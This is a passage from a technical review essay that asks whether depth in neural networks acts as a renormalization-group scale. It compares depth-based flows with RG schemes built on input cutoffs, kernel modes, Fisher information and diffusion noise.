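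Haggi-Mani and Rish measured the effective rank of each layer, roughly the number of independent directions its vectors use. For the short-range chain, the effective rank fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 at the last layer. For the long-range chain, it stayed between about 8 and 11. They conclude that the network keeps what is relevant to the prediction and discards the rest.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. Without attention, the network processes each position separately, and it receives the same zeros at every masked position. As the paper explains, the best it can do is learn how often each symbol occurs. The paper doesn't mention that correlations therefore play no part in training. Shuffling every sequence would destroy the correlations without changing the training problem or the effective ranks. The difference between the chains must come from something else, most likely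 the symbol frequencies, which were nearly uniform in the short-range chain and very uneven in the other.

The training loss also ignores the network's output for visible symbols, and those are the vectors whose rank the paper reports. (By the paper's description, training could not change the input layer, whose gradient is zero when its input is zero. Yet the reported rank there drops from 16.0 to 14.4.)

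Haggi-Mani and Rish also found that most of the change happened at a few points in the network. In the long-range case, layers 2 to 5 were almost identical, which they interpret as an RG fixed point. But at a fixed point, an RG step still replaces every configuration with a coarser one, and only the probability distribution stays the same. Their measure compares the vectors for the same inputs before and after a layer, so a value near zero means that the layer has done almost nothing, which residual connections make easy.

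Dehghani (2025), in *Depth as Successive Coarse-Graining in Plain MLPs*, proposes an information-theoretic framework in which each layer preserves information relevant to the task and discards the rest. The project's summary presents this as a result about deep networks in general, but gives no measurements. Part of the claim holds for any plain network, whatever its weights, because each layer is a function of the one before, so information about the input can't increase with depth. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) finds that relevant information can't increase either, and adds that some of it may be lost. Supporting Dehghani's claim would require showing that irrelevant information falls much faster than relevant information, and that training causes the difference.

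*A Renormalization Group Framework for Scale-Invariant Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Liaw, 2025), a two-page student abstract, starts from the same analogy and proposes new activation functions and a training procedure that enforce scale invariance. According to its summary, which gives no experimental figures, the procedure converges to fixed points with scale-invariant features. Even a successful test would mainly show that these methods can build scale invariance into a network, not that ordinary training produces it.

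## Whether depth meets the requirements of a renormalization scale

Coarse-graining alone does not make a network layer an RG step. De Mello Koch and colleagues turned to the RG because they think deep learning coarse-grains and see coarse-graining as a key ingredient of the RG, but an RG step must also produce the same kind of description it started with, use some notion of distance, and preserve chosen observables. Random and trained networks have difficulty meeting different requirements, and some of these difficulties suggest that depth corresponds to time rather than scale.

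### Removing variables

Representation group flow, the change in the preactivation distribution from layer to layer, removes variables in an obvious sense. For a given input, a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each has a joint distribution over 1,000 hidden preactivations. Integrating out the first layer leaves 900, integrating out the second leaves 800, and so on until only the output remains.

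A random layer also resembles Kadanoff's operator, which gives the probabilities of the new spins given the old ones. Averaging over a layer's weights gives the probabilities of its preactivations given the previous layer's. These probabilities add up to one, so Kadanoff's trace condition holds automatically. But Kadanoff's scheme needs fewer new spins than old ones, and a network of constant width has the same number of neurons in every layer. Making the network narrow with depth would hardly affect the flow, because the recursion for $K$ doesn't contain the width and would be the same if the layers got wider. In an RG step, by contrast, the block size determines how fast the couplings change.

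A more basic objection is that integrating out earlier layers works for any Markov chain, meaning any sequence of random quantities in which each depends only on the one before. The Ising chain is an example. Suppose its first spin points up, and sum over the other spins one at a time from the left. Each sum leaves a field $h$ acting on the next spin, which obeys

$$\tanh h_{i+1}=\tanh J\,\tanh h_i .$$

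Here, too, a coupling runs towards a fixed point, $h=0$, by an exact recursion. Physicists call this the transfer-matrix method and use it to solve the chain without changing the lattice spacing. The table compares it with decimation for $J=1$.

| Distance in sites | Field from summing site by site | Coupling from decimation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (no steps) |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 (one step) |
| 3 | 0.47 | – |
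| 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 (two steps) |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 (three steps) |

Summing from the left and decimation give the same numbers, but summing advances one site per step while decimation doubles the distance. Reaching a spin 1,024 sites away takes about a thousand sums from the left but only ten RG steps. Whether depth is a scale therefore depends on whether adding a layer is like adding a site or like doubling the spacing, and the Markov property doesn't determine which.

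Integrating out earlier layers also does not determine which end of the sequence is coarse. Lin and colleagues describe the Planck satellite's data as the end of a Markov chain. About ten cosmological parameters determine the density fluctuations of the early universe, which take about $10^4$ numbers to describe. These determine the pattern of the cosmic microwave background ($10^8$ numbers), then the sky maps at different frequencies ($10^9$), and finally the telescope's measurements ($10^{12}$). Integrating out the earlier levels gives the distribution of the measurements by the same formula that gives the distribution of a network's output, even though this chain runs from the coarsest description to the finest.

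A single trained network has no random weights to average over, so each layer's values determine the next layer's, and the only randomness is in the data. Summing over the earlier layer then merges only those inputs that the next layer maps to the same values. If no two inputs map to the same values, the sum relabels the configurations without removing any information.

Counting neurons doesn't show whether depth acts as a renormalization scale in image classifiers either. A block-spin transformation replaces each block of spins with one number, so the number of variables falls by the same factor as the number of positions. ResNet-50 takes in 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel in a 224 by 224 grid. Its first layer puts out 802,816 numbers and its last convolutional layer 100,352. That last layer has one position for every 1,024 pixels in the image, but only a third fewer variables, because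 each position has 2,048 numbers instead of three.

Averaging over weights also means something different from averaging over spins. The spins of a warm magnet keep changing, so a single magnet passes through many of the configurations in its ensemble. A network's initial weights are fixed once drawn, which physicists call quenched disorder. The ensemble average then describes an individual sample only if large samples all behave alike. This is a good assumption for random networks that are much wider than they are deep.

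### Keeping the same form

The weight-side claim better meets the requirement that a step return the same kind of description. To first order in $1/n$, the action has a quadratic and a quartic term in every layer after the first. If $C_b$ and $C_W$ are the same in every layer, the map from one layer's couplings to the next layer's is also the same, so one can repeat the step and look for fixed points, as with a magnet.

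The action stays simple for different reasons in physics and in a random network, though. A physicist can drop irrelevant couplings because they shrink under further steps, so the simplified description gets better as the flow goes on. In a random network, the dropped terms are small because the network is wide. They grow with depth relative to the terms that remain, so the simplified description gets worse with every layer.

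A renormalization step should also remove variables while returning a system of the same type, and it is hard for a layer to do both. Layers of equal width remove no variables, and narrowing layers return a smaller system. Physicists avoid this conflict by using an infinite lattice, but that doesn't help much here. If the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, $V/n$ vanishes, and so does the interaction whose flow was of interest.

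A trained network generally has different weights in each layer, so its layers don't repeat a single map. Nobody knows a Hamiltonian for photographs, or whether one would keep its form from layer to layer. The random hierarchy model, the artificial data with a known tree of symbols, is a favourable exception. Decoding its lowest level leaves data of the same type with one level fewer, although its designers built in that property. A trained convolutional network decoded roughly one level per layer.

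### Rescaling and the choice of weight variance

An RG step ends with rescaling. Physicists measure lengths in new units and often also multiply the field by a constant, which they have some freedom to choose. In Lin and colleagues' model of images, averaging $2\times2$ blocks of pixels leaves the parameter $y_1$ unchanged and multiplies $y_0$ by 4. Also doubling the field after every step keeps $y_0$ fixed and divides $y_1$ by 4. Both descriptions are correct and predict the same images.

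Tuning $C_W$ resembles this choice, and for a ReLU network without biases the resemblance is exact. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive constant multiplies the preactivations by that constant and does nothing else. The angle between two inputs changes with depth in the same way for every $C_W$, and so does the ratio $V/K^2$, which is $5(\ell-1)$ whether the signal explodes, vanishes or stays the same size. Setting $C_W=2$ picks the units in which $K$ stands still. (The choice still matters in practice, because computers can't store arbitrarily large or small numbers and gradients depend on the size of the signal.)

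The resemblance fails for $\tanh$. The function bends when its input is around 1, which gives it a unit of its own, so multiplying the weights by a constant changes what the network computes. Without biases, the signal dies out at $C_W=0.8$, while at $C_W=1.5$ it settles at a finite size and nearby inputs drift apart. No change of units turns one network into the other. Tuning $C_W$ here changes the network itself and not just its description, much as bringing a magnet to its critical temperature changes the magnet.

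A fully connected network has no lengths, so the rescaling of lengths has no counterpart there. Greenspan and colleagues add in a footnote that rescaling in physics keeps the units of measurement consistent, but the numbers in a network have no units, so any rescaling must rest on other principles, which they describe as "currently unknown".

### Distance within a layer and between layers

Swapping any two neurons in a fully connected layer, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes. For Gaussian random weights the symmetry is larger, since rotating the vector of preactivations also leaves the ensemble unchanged. No combination of neurons is smoother or coarser than any other, so there is no equivalent of the long-wavelength modes that renormalization would keep. The quartic term couples every pair of neurons with the same strength, as in a magnet whose spins all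 interact equally, and mean-field theory is enough to describe such a magnet.

Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, write that there is "no meaningful notion of distance within a given layer", but that layer 1 is closer to layer 2 than to layer 3, because layer 1 can affect layer 3 only through layer 2. Their argument assumes a network without skip connections. A residual connection around a single layer barely weakens the argument, because the running vector still depends only on its value one layer earlier. Connections that skip several layers would undermine it.

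Convolutional networks do have distance within a layer, because their neurons sit on a grid and respond to small patches. Pooling replaces each block of grid positions with one, for instance by averaging, which is close to a block-spin step. But the scale in such a network is the grid spacing, which changes only at pooling layers or layers whose filters skip positions. Adding ten ordinary convolutional layers makes the network deeper without changing the spacing.

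Neighbouring variables are harder to identify in other networks. Greenspan and colleagues list several possibilities, including neighbouring pixels or tokens and inputs to which the network responds similarly. They warn that coarse-graining can give cryptic or highly non-local descriptions if the chosen notion of distance doesn't match how the network couples its variables.

### Depth as time

The correlation length of the Ising chain, measured in lattice spacings, halves with every RG step. The correlation depth of a random network, the number of layers over which the similarity of two inputs approaches its limit, stays the same as one moves deeper into the network. Depth also seems to correspond to distance along the chain rather than to RG steps, because in the ordered phase a small difference between two inputs shrinks as $\chi_\perp^{\,\ell}$, which has the same form as the chain's $(\tanh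 J)^r$ with the layer number in place of the distance.

Depth can reasonably be defended as a scale. Close to an RG fixed point, disturbances also change by a constant factor per step. For example, the chance that two neighbouring spins disagree doubles with each step near absolute zero. One could therefore read $\chi_\perp$ as that kind of factor and $\ell$ as the logarithm of a length. The slow decay at critical initialization would also fit. In a critical $\tanh$ network, $K$ falls by about $2K^2$ per layer, and the strength of electric charge in quantum electrodynamics obeys an equation of the same form, with the logarithm of distance in place of depth.

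The recursions alone are not enough to decide between the two readings. Reading depth as a scale would be more plausible if each layer multiplied some length by a fixed factor, but a fully connected network has no length to test this on.

*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) describes how changing a single input pixel affects random convolutional networks without pooling. In the chaotic phase, the affected region grows in proportion to depth. On the phase boundary, with very many channels (numbers per grid position), its width grows as $\sqrt\ell$, as in diffusion. Going from 16 layers to 64 therefore doubles the width. If each layer doubled the scale, those 48 additional layers would multiply it by $2^{48}$. This seems to me the clearest evidence that depth in a plain network is not the logarithm of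 a length.

Grosvenor and Jefferson build a field theory in which the layer number becomes a continuous time and a layer of $N$ neurons becomes a field with $N$ components at a single point of space. The depth to which a network can be trained corresponds to the correlation length, and the total depth sets the size of the system. The theory also covers recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step and whose depth is literally time.

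They work far from the first and last layers, where they assume the statistics no longer change from one layer to the next, so there is no flow with depth. In their introduction, they still call the appearance of non-Gaussian terms in later layers "precisely analogous" to an RG flow, because both come from summing over earlier variables. But they leave an RG analysis of their own theory to future work.

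The theory gives corrections to the correlation length that depend on the ratio of depth to width. Grosvenor and Jefferson had also hoped to learn whether finite width moves the critical point. With $C_b=0.05$, networks 784 neurons wide appear to be critical at $C_W\approx1.55$, while the infinite-width theory predicts 1.76. Their corrections didn't move the predicted critical point, but that may only be because their method breaks down there.

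Tamai and colleagues compare random networks with physical systems that have an absorbing state, which a system can enter but cannot leave. In a network, this is the state in which two different inputs produce identical signals. Once two signals are identical in one layer, they stay identical in every later layer, because a network with fixed weights is deterministic. The difference between the signals dies out in the ordered phase and persists in the chaotic phase.

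They measure the difference by $\rho=1-c$, where $c$ is the correlation between the two signals. For fully connected networks with $\tanh$ or similar activations, they propose that on the phase boundary

$$\frac{d\rho}{d\ell}=-\kappa\rho^2-\frac{\mu}{n}\rho .$$

The first term gives $\rho\approx1/\kappa\ell$ at infinite width, the mean-field result for absorbing transitions. The second corrects for finite width. For $\tanh$ with $C_b=0.09$ and $C_W\approx1.95$, they calculate $\kappa\approx0.23$, so $\rho$ is about 0.04 in layer 100 of a very wide network. Fitting simulations gave them $\mu\approx0.66$, so the correction dominates at a depth of about one and a half widths. Their curves for widths from 50 to 400 collapse onto one another when $n\rho$ is plotted against $\ell/n$, which supports the form of the equation but not any independent prediction of $\mu$.

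Convolutional networks with few channels behaved differently. Their curves matched directed percolation, a standard model of something that spreads to neighbouring sites or dies out as time passes. The exponents imply very different rates of decay on the phase boundary:

| Random $\tanh$ network | Matching class | Decay of $\rho$ | Reduction from layer 10 to layer 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, very wide | Mean field | $\ell^{-1}$ | 100-fold |
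| Convolutional, one-dimensional | Directed percolation | $\ell^{-0.16}$ | 2-fold |
| Convolutional, two-dimensional | Directed percolation | $\ell^{-0.45}$ | 8-fold |

The match is numerical and has some weak points. Tamai and colleagues chose the critical weight variance that made the curves coincide. Slightly below the transition, $\rho$ could level off instead of vanishing, which they attribute to two signals hardly ever becoming exactly equal. Directed percolation also gives every site its own random events, whereas a convolutional layer applies the same random filters everywhere, so it isn't obvious in advance that the two should agree. Still, it makes sense that the first row differs from the others, because only the convolutional networks have a space for a difference between signals to spread through.

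If depth is time, one can still use the RG, but it has to act on depth. Tamai and colleagues implicitly use it this way when they call the noise from a small number of channels a relevant perturbation. They mean that its effect grows when one views the network over longer distances and more layers.

In a fully connected network, a simple version of the same step is to treat every two layers as one. The factor $\chi_\perp$ becomes $\chi_\perp^2$ and the correlation depth halves, just as decimation squares $\tanh J$ and halves the correlation length. In a critical ReLU network, each layer adds a relative variance of $5/n$ to the signal's strength, so a merged pair adds about $10/n$, like a single layer of half the width. Depth and effective width therefore both halve, and $L/n$ stays the same. This procedure removes variables and shortens the correlation length, as an RG step should. The scale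 is then the number of layers merged into one, and depth is the length measured with it.

### Which observables to preserve

Integrating out the earlier layers leaves the distribution of the output unchanged. This is true of any variables kept from any joint distribution, so it doesn't by itself show that the procedure preserves a chosen observable in the sense renormalization requires. The output need not retain any information about the input. In the ordered phase of a very deep network, for example, the procedure is still exact even though the output is nearly the same for every input.

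For trained networks, the requirement leads to a broader argument by Lin and colleagues, separate from their free-energy counterexample to the Boltzmann machine mapping. They argue that the RG is closer to supervised learning than to unsupervised learning, to which some researchers had linked it, because a physicist decides beforehand to predict large-scale properties, which play the role of labels. Without that decision, nothing makes one simplified description more natural than another.

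Their image model shows what depends on the decision. Suppose that the first three parameters are 1 for one class of images and that a second class differs only in having $y_2=2$. In this model a wave with wavenumber $k$ has a variance proportional to

$$\frac{1}{y_0+y_1k^2+y_2k^4}.$$

For waves about three pixels long, $k=2$, and the denominators are 21 and 37. The second class has 43% less variance at that wavelength, so a single large image is enough to tell the classes apart. Each averaging step multiplies $y_0$ by 4 and divides $y_2$ by 4. After four steps, $y_0$ is 256 in both classes, and $y_2$ is 1/256 in one and 2/256 in the other. For waves about three new pixels long, the variances differ by about 0.02%, so the classes look the same.

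Suppose instead that the second class differs in $y_0$, which equals 2. The variances at $k=2$ differ by less than 5% in the original image but by almost a factor of two after four steps. A classifier for these two classes can average away the fine detail, but a classifier for the first pair, which might be two kinds of cloth, has to keep the detail that the RG would discard.

Schwab and Mehta didn't address this argument in their reply, though they wrote that in the RG "one often aims to preserve the long wavelength part of a distribution", which is also a choice of observables. But "supervised" overstates the point. A physicist needs no labelled examples, and the same choice of long wavelengths works for many different questions about a magnet. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network also found correct block spins without labels, by maximizing information about distant spins. Somebody still had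 to decide that distant spins were what mattered, and the usual training objectives don't include that decision.

Lin and colleagues also argue for depth. They prove that if a Markov chain of steps generates the data, as with the satellite measurements, one can work back to the cause one step at a time, and that each backward step needs only a summary from the step before and loses no further relevant information. A deep network could devote one or a few layers to each step. Their proof shows that suitable functions exist, but it does not show that training finds them.

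But the steps needn't run from fine to coarse. In their example of a picture of a cat or a dog, the choice of animal comes first, followed by its shape and posture, its rendering as a two-dimensional image, a random shift and change of size, and finally a random background. A network that reverses this process removes the background first, and the background can be the largest thing in the picture. Depth would then count the steps that produced the picture, whatever their size.

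Lin and colleagues allow that some generalized form of renormalization might replace the change of scale with another transformation. They write that whether to call it renormalization is a matter of semantics, and that it remains to be seen "whether or not semantics has teeth", meaning whether thinking about fixed points gives concrete insight into learning algorithms.

Treating depth as a renormalization scale has given some results for random networks. The fixed points of the kernel recursion led to critical initialization and to a usable estimate of how deep a network can be and still train, though theorists can derive both by iterating a map, without the renormalization group. The comparison with absorbing transitions also gives a prediction that the fully connected theory doesn't. Tamai and colleagues suggest comparing the depth of critical two-dimensional convolutional networks with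 the image width raised to the power of about 1.8, instead of the width itself. For an image 224 pixels wide, that is roughly 14,000 layers, ignoring an unknown constant, so the prediction has little bearing on the networks people build.

Fixed points have explained much less about trained networks. The flow of Boltzmann machines towards the critical temperature came largely from the network used to measure temperature, and the reported fixed point in a residual network consisted of layers that barely changed their input.

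Greenspan and colleagues, who want to use renormalization to interpret trained networks, don't assume that depth is the right scale or that a single right scale exists. They see no fundamental reason why networks must have the fixed points that physicists rely on. They propose testing a scheme by discarding the components it labels as fine detail and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. If it changes a lot, the scheme may have the wrong direction for its scale. They expect the similarities between physical systems and AI systems to lead to "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence".

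## Renormalization schemes that use another scale

Since 2020, physicists have proposed RG schemes for neural networks in which the scale is the size of the inputs, the order in which a network learns patterns, or the precision with which data determine its weights. These schemes keep the network's depth fixed and give layers no special role.

In *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024) ask three questions about any renormalization scheme: what its scale is, which detailed description the flow starts from, and whether the flow is tractable or makes something else easier to calculate.

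Jefferson and colleagues sort earlier analogies by where the renormalization flow starts and ends and what its scale is. Mehta and Schwab claim that a layer coarse-grains data, so their flow starts from the distribution of the data and ends with the features that the layer keeps. Work on random networks starts from the distribution over the functions they compute, but researchers disagree about the scale. A third line of work starts from a fully trained model and removes data until only a random network is left. Jefferson and colleagues knew of no case in which this third approach had predicted how well a network generalizes, which their own scheme aims to do.

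### A cutoff on the inputs

Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, treat a whole network as one random function $f(x)$ and compare it with a field, with the input $x$ in the role of position. This gives them the notion of distance that a fully connected layer lacks. At infinite width $f$ has a Gaussian distribution. At finite width the action gains further terms,

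$$\Delta S=\int_{-\Lambda}^{\Lambda}d^dx\,\big[g_4f(x)^4+g_6f(x)^6\big],$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. The cutoff $\Lambda$ is there because the integral over all possible inputs can diverge. For images of digits, Halverson and colleagues liken it to a limit on brightness and darkness, set far beyond the values in any real image.

The networks don't depend on $\Lambda$, so averages of their outputs can't either, and the couplings have to change to compensate when $\Lambda$ is raised. For a ReLU network without biases, the effect of $g_4$ on the average of four outputs is proportional to $g_4\Lambda^{d+4}$. The $d$ comes from the volume of the input space, and the 4 comes from four factors of the kernel, each of which grows in proportion to $|x|$. So $g_4$ has to fall as $\Lambda^{-(d+4)}$ and $g_6$ as $\Lambda^{-(d+6)}$, which makes both couplings irrelevant. For two-dimensional inputs,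 doubling the cutoff divides $g_4$ by 64 and $g_6$ by 256.

Halverson and colleagues tested this on random networks with one hidden layer and one, two or three inputs, and found the predicted slopes of about −5, −6 and −7. But they calculate $g_4$ by dividing a measured departure from a Gaussian by an integral, and only the integral depends on $\Lambda$. The slopes therefore come from the integral and are weak evidence about the networks. In another test, which could have failed, they fitted $g_4$ to averages of four outputs, then used it to predict averages of six outputs and averages at new inputs. The predictions held with this single number as the only correction to the Gaussian theory.

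They also argue that $g_6$ becomes negligible at a large cutoff because it falls faster than $g_4$. This seems wrong, because the integral that multiplies $g_6$ grows as fast as $g_6$ falls, so the effect of $g_6$ on the outputs does not change. The better reason to drop $g_6$, which they also give, is that it carries an extra factor of one over the width.

### How the quartic coupling can be both relevant and irrelevant

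Roberts and Yaida call the quartic interaction relevant because $V/(nK^2)$ grows with depth. Halverson and colleagues call it irrelevant. Both classifications are correct because Halverson and colleagues vary a scale other than depth.

In a wide critical ReLU network, this ratio roughly doubles between layers 11 and 21, which one can measure by simulating such networks. Raising $\Lambda$, by contrast, has no measurable effect, because the networks and their outputs stay the same. The coupling $g_4$ shrinks so that the product $g_4\Lambda^{d+4}$ stays constant, and it is "irrelevant" only in this sense, since the networks don't become more Gaussian. Halverson and colleagues' scheme also doesn't remove any variables, which is the main thing physicists expect an RG step to do.

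Halverson and colleagues point out that whether a coupling is called relevant also depends on the direction of the flow. If the cutoff decreases instead of increasing, $g_4$ grows and counts as relevant.

A coupling that is irrelevant in the RG sense may still be needed. They keep $g_4$ because it is the leading cause of any departure from the Gaussian theory, and they compare it with the interaction that makes the sky blue. That interaction is irrelevant, but it is the lowest-order term through which neutral atoms can scatter light.

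They are also cautious about comparing flows from layer to layer with RG flows, and borrow the phrase "spiritual resemblance" to describe the relation. In their framework, the number of neurons in a layer is the number of fields, and each layer's action depends on the activation functions before it, so more than the couplings can change between layers. They say the analogy might be more direct if all layers had the same width and activation function.

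### Integrating out what a network cannot learn

Very wide networks, trained under suitable conditions, make the same predictions as a statistical method called Gaussian process regression. Jefferson and colleagues apply the RG to this method. They write the network's output as a sum of modes,

$$f(x)=\sum_k f_k\,\phi_k(x),$$

where the $\phi_k$ are fixed patterns over the space of inputs, namely the eigenfunctions of the output's kernel for the given distribution of data. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of $f_k$ in a random network. Numbering the modes from the largest $\lambda_k$ to the smallest puts the patterns that the network readily produces first.

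Suppose that the target function has components $y_k$ and that the network sees $P$ examples with noise of variance $\kappa$, known as the ridge parameter. When the noise is strong, the average prediction is

$$\bar f_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa/P}\,y_k .$$

The network learns nearly all of a mode if $\lambda_k$ is well above $\kappa/P$ and almost none of it if $\lambda_k$ is well below. For example, if $\lambda_k=1/k^2$ and $P/\kappa=10{,}000$, it learns 99% of mode 10, half of mode 100 and 1% of mode 1,000.

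Jefferson and colleagues integrate out the unlearnable modes, starting with the smallest $\lambda_k$. Modes that the network can't learn act as extra noise on the ones it can. If the modes' values are roughly Gaussian across the data, the only effect of removing mode $k$ is to raise the ridge parameter $\kappa$ by $\lambda_k$. If they aren't, $\kappa$ also comes to depend on the input. The flow stops at the first learnable mode, so the amount of data determines where it ends, whereas the depth flow ends at the depth $L$ that the designer chose.

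The scheme predicts how the error falls as the amount of data $P$ grows. Suppose $\lambda_k$ and $y_k^2$ both fall as $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If the noise is fixed, the threshold mode has $\lambda_k=\kappa/P$, and the total error from the modes beyond it falls as $P^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. If the data have no noise, all the effective noise comes from the unlearned modes. Summing their contributions gives an effective $\kappa$ of about $k^{-\alpha}/\alpha$ at mode $k$, so the threshold is at $k\approx\alpha P$ and the error falls as $P^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha=1$, a hundred times more data reduces the error by a factor of 10 with fixed noise and by a factor of 100 without noise.

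Other theorists had already derived the noiseless exponent and a similar effective ridge parameter without the RG. Jefferson and colleagues call their derivation heuristic, and say that it puts the system at the edge of where its main approximation is valid. Even so, the scheme connects an RG flow to the error of a trained network, whereas the recursions for $K$ and $V$ describe networks only at initialization.

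### The order of kernel modes as a scale

That scheme removes modes but doesn't rescale the remaining ones. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) adds the rescaling, which provides a way to classify couplings as relevant or irrelevant.

They consider networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise. After long enough training the weights settle into an equilibrium distribution, like the spins of a magnet at a fixed temperature. For an infinitely wide network the action of the outputs, averaged over datasets, is

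$$S=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{\Lambda}\left[\frac{f_k^2}{\lambda_k}+\frac P\kappa\,(f_k-y_k)^2\right],$$

where the cutoff $\Lambda$ is now the number of modes. (At one point their text has the condition for learning a mode backwards, but the formula beside it is right.)

They assume power laws, $\lambda_k\propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and $y_k^2\propto k^{-(1+\beta)}$. Many real datasets have kernel spectra close to the first of these. For $\alpha=1$ the first term in the action is proportional to $k^2f_k^2$, which is the form of the $y_1$ term in Lin and colleagues' model of images, with the mode number in place of the wavenumber. The ratio $P/\kappa$ plays the part of their $y_0$, which physicists would call a mass term. Modes above

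$$k_P=(P/\kappa)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

are mostly unlearned. Far above this threshold the mass term hardly matters, and the action looks the same at every scale.

One RG step removes the modes between $\Lambda/b$ and $\Lambda$, multiplies the remaining mode numbers by $b$ so that the highest is $\Lambda$ again, and rescales $f_k$ to keep the first term fixed. This increases the ratio $P/\kappa$ by a factor of $b^{1+\alpha}$. For $\alpha=1$, halving the number of modes quadruples this ratio, just as $2\times2$ blocking quadruples $y_0$. With 1,000 modes and a threshold at mode 100, reducing the number of modes by a total factor of $b=10$ lowers the cutoff to the threshold. The flow stops there because the network can learn most of the remaining modes.

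### Why the scaling dimension becomes an interval

Finite width, or a change in the loss function, adds an interaction. With $\Delta_k=f_k-y_k$ for the error in mode $k$, Peraza Coppola and colleagues approximate the simplest one as

$$PU\Big(\sum_k\Delta_k^2\Big)^2 .$$

In physics, a coupling's scaling dimension is the power of $b$ with which it grows under rescaling. $U$ doesn't have a single such power, because each inner sum pairs a mode with itself. Rescaling requires treating $k$ as continuous, and "the same mode" then means "within the same interval of length one". Multiplying the mode numbers by $b$ stretches that interval to length $b$.

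The average error varies smoothly with $k$, so an interval $b$ times longer contributes $b$ times as much. The random fluctuations of different modes are independent, so a longer interval doesn't increase their contribution. In the simplest case, $\beta=1+\alpha$, the interaction therefore grows as $b^{2\beta}$ where it acts through average errors and as $b^{2\beta-1}$ where it acts through fluctuations. Higher-order terms in $U$ mix the two. Peraza Coppola and colleagues assign $U$ the whole "scaling interval" from $2\beta-1$ to $2\beta$. A coupling is relevant if its entire interval is positive, as it is for $U$, and irrelevant if its entire interval is negative.

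Unlike in ordinary RG, the interaction doesn't quite keep its form from one step to the next. The flow equations contain $b$ explicitly, and they lack the fixed point that a field theory with a quartic coupling normally has at its phase transition. The depth flow comes closer to keeping the same form at each step, since it can use the same recursion in every layer.

### More data, weaker interaction

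The flow has a fixed point at its fine-grained end, where the interaction vanishes and the network is a Gaussian process. An example with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=2$, 1,000 modes and $U$ fixed at the cutoff shows why this matters for learning.

| $P/\kappa$ | Threshold mode $k_P$ | Reduction $b$ before the flow stops | Growth of $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 250,000 | 500 | 2 | 8 to 16 times |

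With 25 times more data, the flow is shorter, so $U$ grows less. The interaction at the threshold is weaker even after accounting for the explicit factor of $P$ in front of it. A coupling that is relevant along the flow therefore has less effect as data increase, and networks that differ in $U$ become more alike. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call this a form of universality.

The corrections due to $U$ shrink slowly relative to the loss of the Gaussian process. In the numerical example, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.3$, that loss has one part that falls as $P^{-1/4}$, from errors in the average prediction, and another that falls as $P^{-1/6}$, from fluctuations. The leading corrections fall as $P^{-1/2}$, $P^{-5/12}$ and $P^{-1/3}$. The ratio of the slowest correction to the loss falls only as $P^{-1/6}$, so making that ratio ten times smaller takes a million times as much data. They conclude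 that the corrections may be significant at any realistic amount of data.

The RG prediction was closer to long simulations of noisy training than either the Gaussian theory or a first-order correction to it, for both the average error and the fluctuations in each mode. The remaining discrepancies were largest at intermediate modes, near the learning threshold, where the interaction matters most.

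A further test used the flow to relate two training runs. With the same settings, a system trained on 500 examples had larger errors than one trained on 1,000. Following the flow from the larger system down to half as many modes gave new values of $\kappa$ and $U$, and with these the 500-example system matched the larger one in the modes they shared. Much of this match would come from halving $\kappa$ along with $P$, which is enough in the Gaussian theory because only $P/\kappa$ matters there. The flow adds the correction that the interaction requires. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also say that the method relies heavily on strong regularization. In that regime their theory gives the same error on training data and new data, so it can't describe overfitting.

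The fixed point describes a network whose internal features don't change during training. This limitation led Roberts to go beyond infinite width. The theory covers small departures from the fixed point, and it has yet to be compared quantitatively with real networks.

### Parameters that data cannot tell apart

*Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (Howard, Klinger and colleagues, 2024) takes its scale from statistics. Two settings of a network's parameters are hard to tell apart if they give nearly the same distribution of outputs. The Fisher information measures this by how strongly the distribution responds to a small change in a parameter. More data gives finer resolution. If a quantity varies by about 1 between measurements, 100 measurements can distinguish averages about 0.1 apart, and 10,000 can distinguish averages about 0.01 apart.

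Training therefore runs from coarse to fine, and renormalization reverses this direction. One picks a cutoff and either sets the parameters below it to zero or redraws them from their initial distribution. Setting them to zero amounts to pruning, so the scheme makes a directly testable prediction about which weights one can delete without much loss.

For a trained network with a single infinitely wide layer, a cosine-type activation and one output, Howard and colleagues show that this procedure is exactly the same as removing short wavelengths from a free field. They also trained an ensemble of very wide ReLU networks and then renormalized it, and the results support their calculations.

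The coarse end of this flow is an untrained network, while in Jefferson and colleagues' scheme it contains the modes that the network has learned. Both schemes are legitimate, but they keep nearly opposite things, and even physicists who work on the same networks don't agree on what "coarse" means.

### Noise level in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by learning to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to them. In natural images, short wavelengths carry much less variance than long ones, so the added noise hides fine texture before it hides the overall composition. The noise level therefore acts as a scale, and the model generates an image from coarse to fine by removing a little noise at a time. Each step uses the whole network, so the scale is separate from network depth.

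Greenspan and colleagues consider this one of the clearest empirical examples of renormalization-like behaviour in AI. They add that the parallel is incomplete, since a diffusion model approximately inverts a process on individual samples, whereas an RG flow changes the description of an equilibrium ensemble. They also describe how Antonio Sclocchi and colleagues used the random hierarchy model to predict a phase transition when noise is added to an image and then removed. Above a critical amount of noise, the resulting image should no longer belong to the original class. Experiments on real data confirmed the prediction.

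### Comparing the schemes with depth

| Scheme | Scale | What one integrates out | What flows | A prediction one can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, at initialization | Layer number | Earlier layers' preactivations | $K$ and $V$ | Depth at which training fails |
| Halverson and colleagues | Largest input in the action | Nothing | $g_4$ and $g_6$ | Averages of six outputs |
| Jefferson and colleagues | Order of kernel modes | Unlearnable output modes | Ridge parameter | Exponent of the learning curve |
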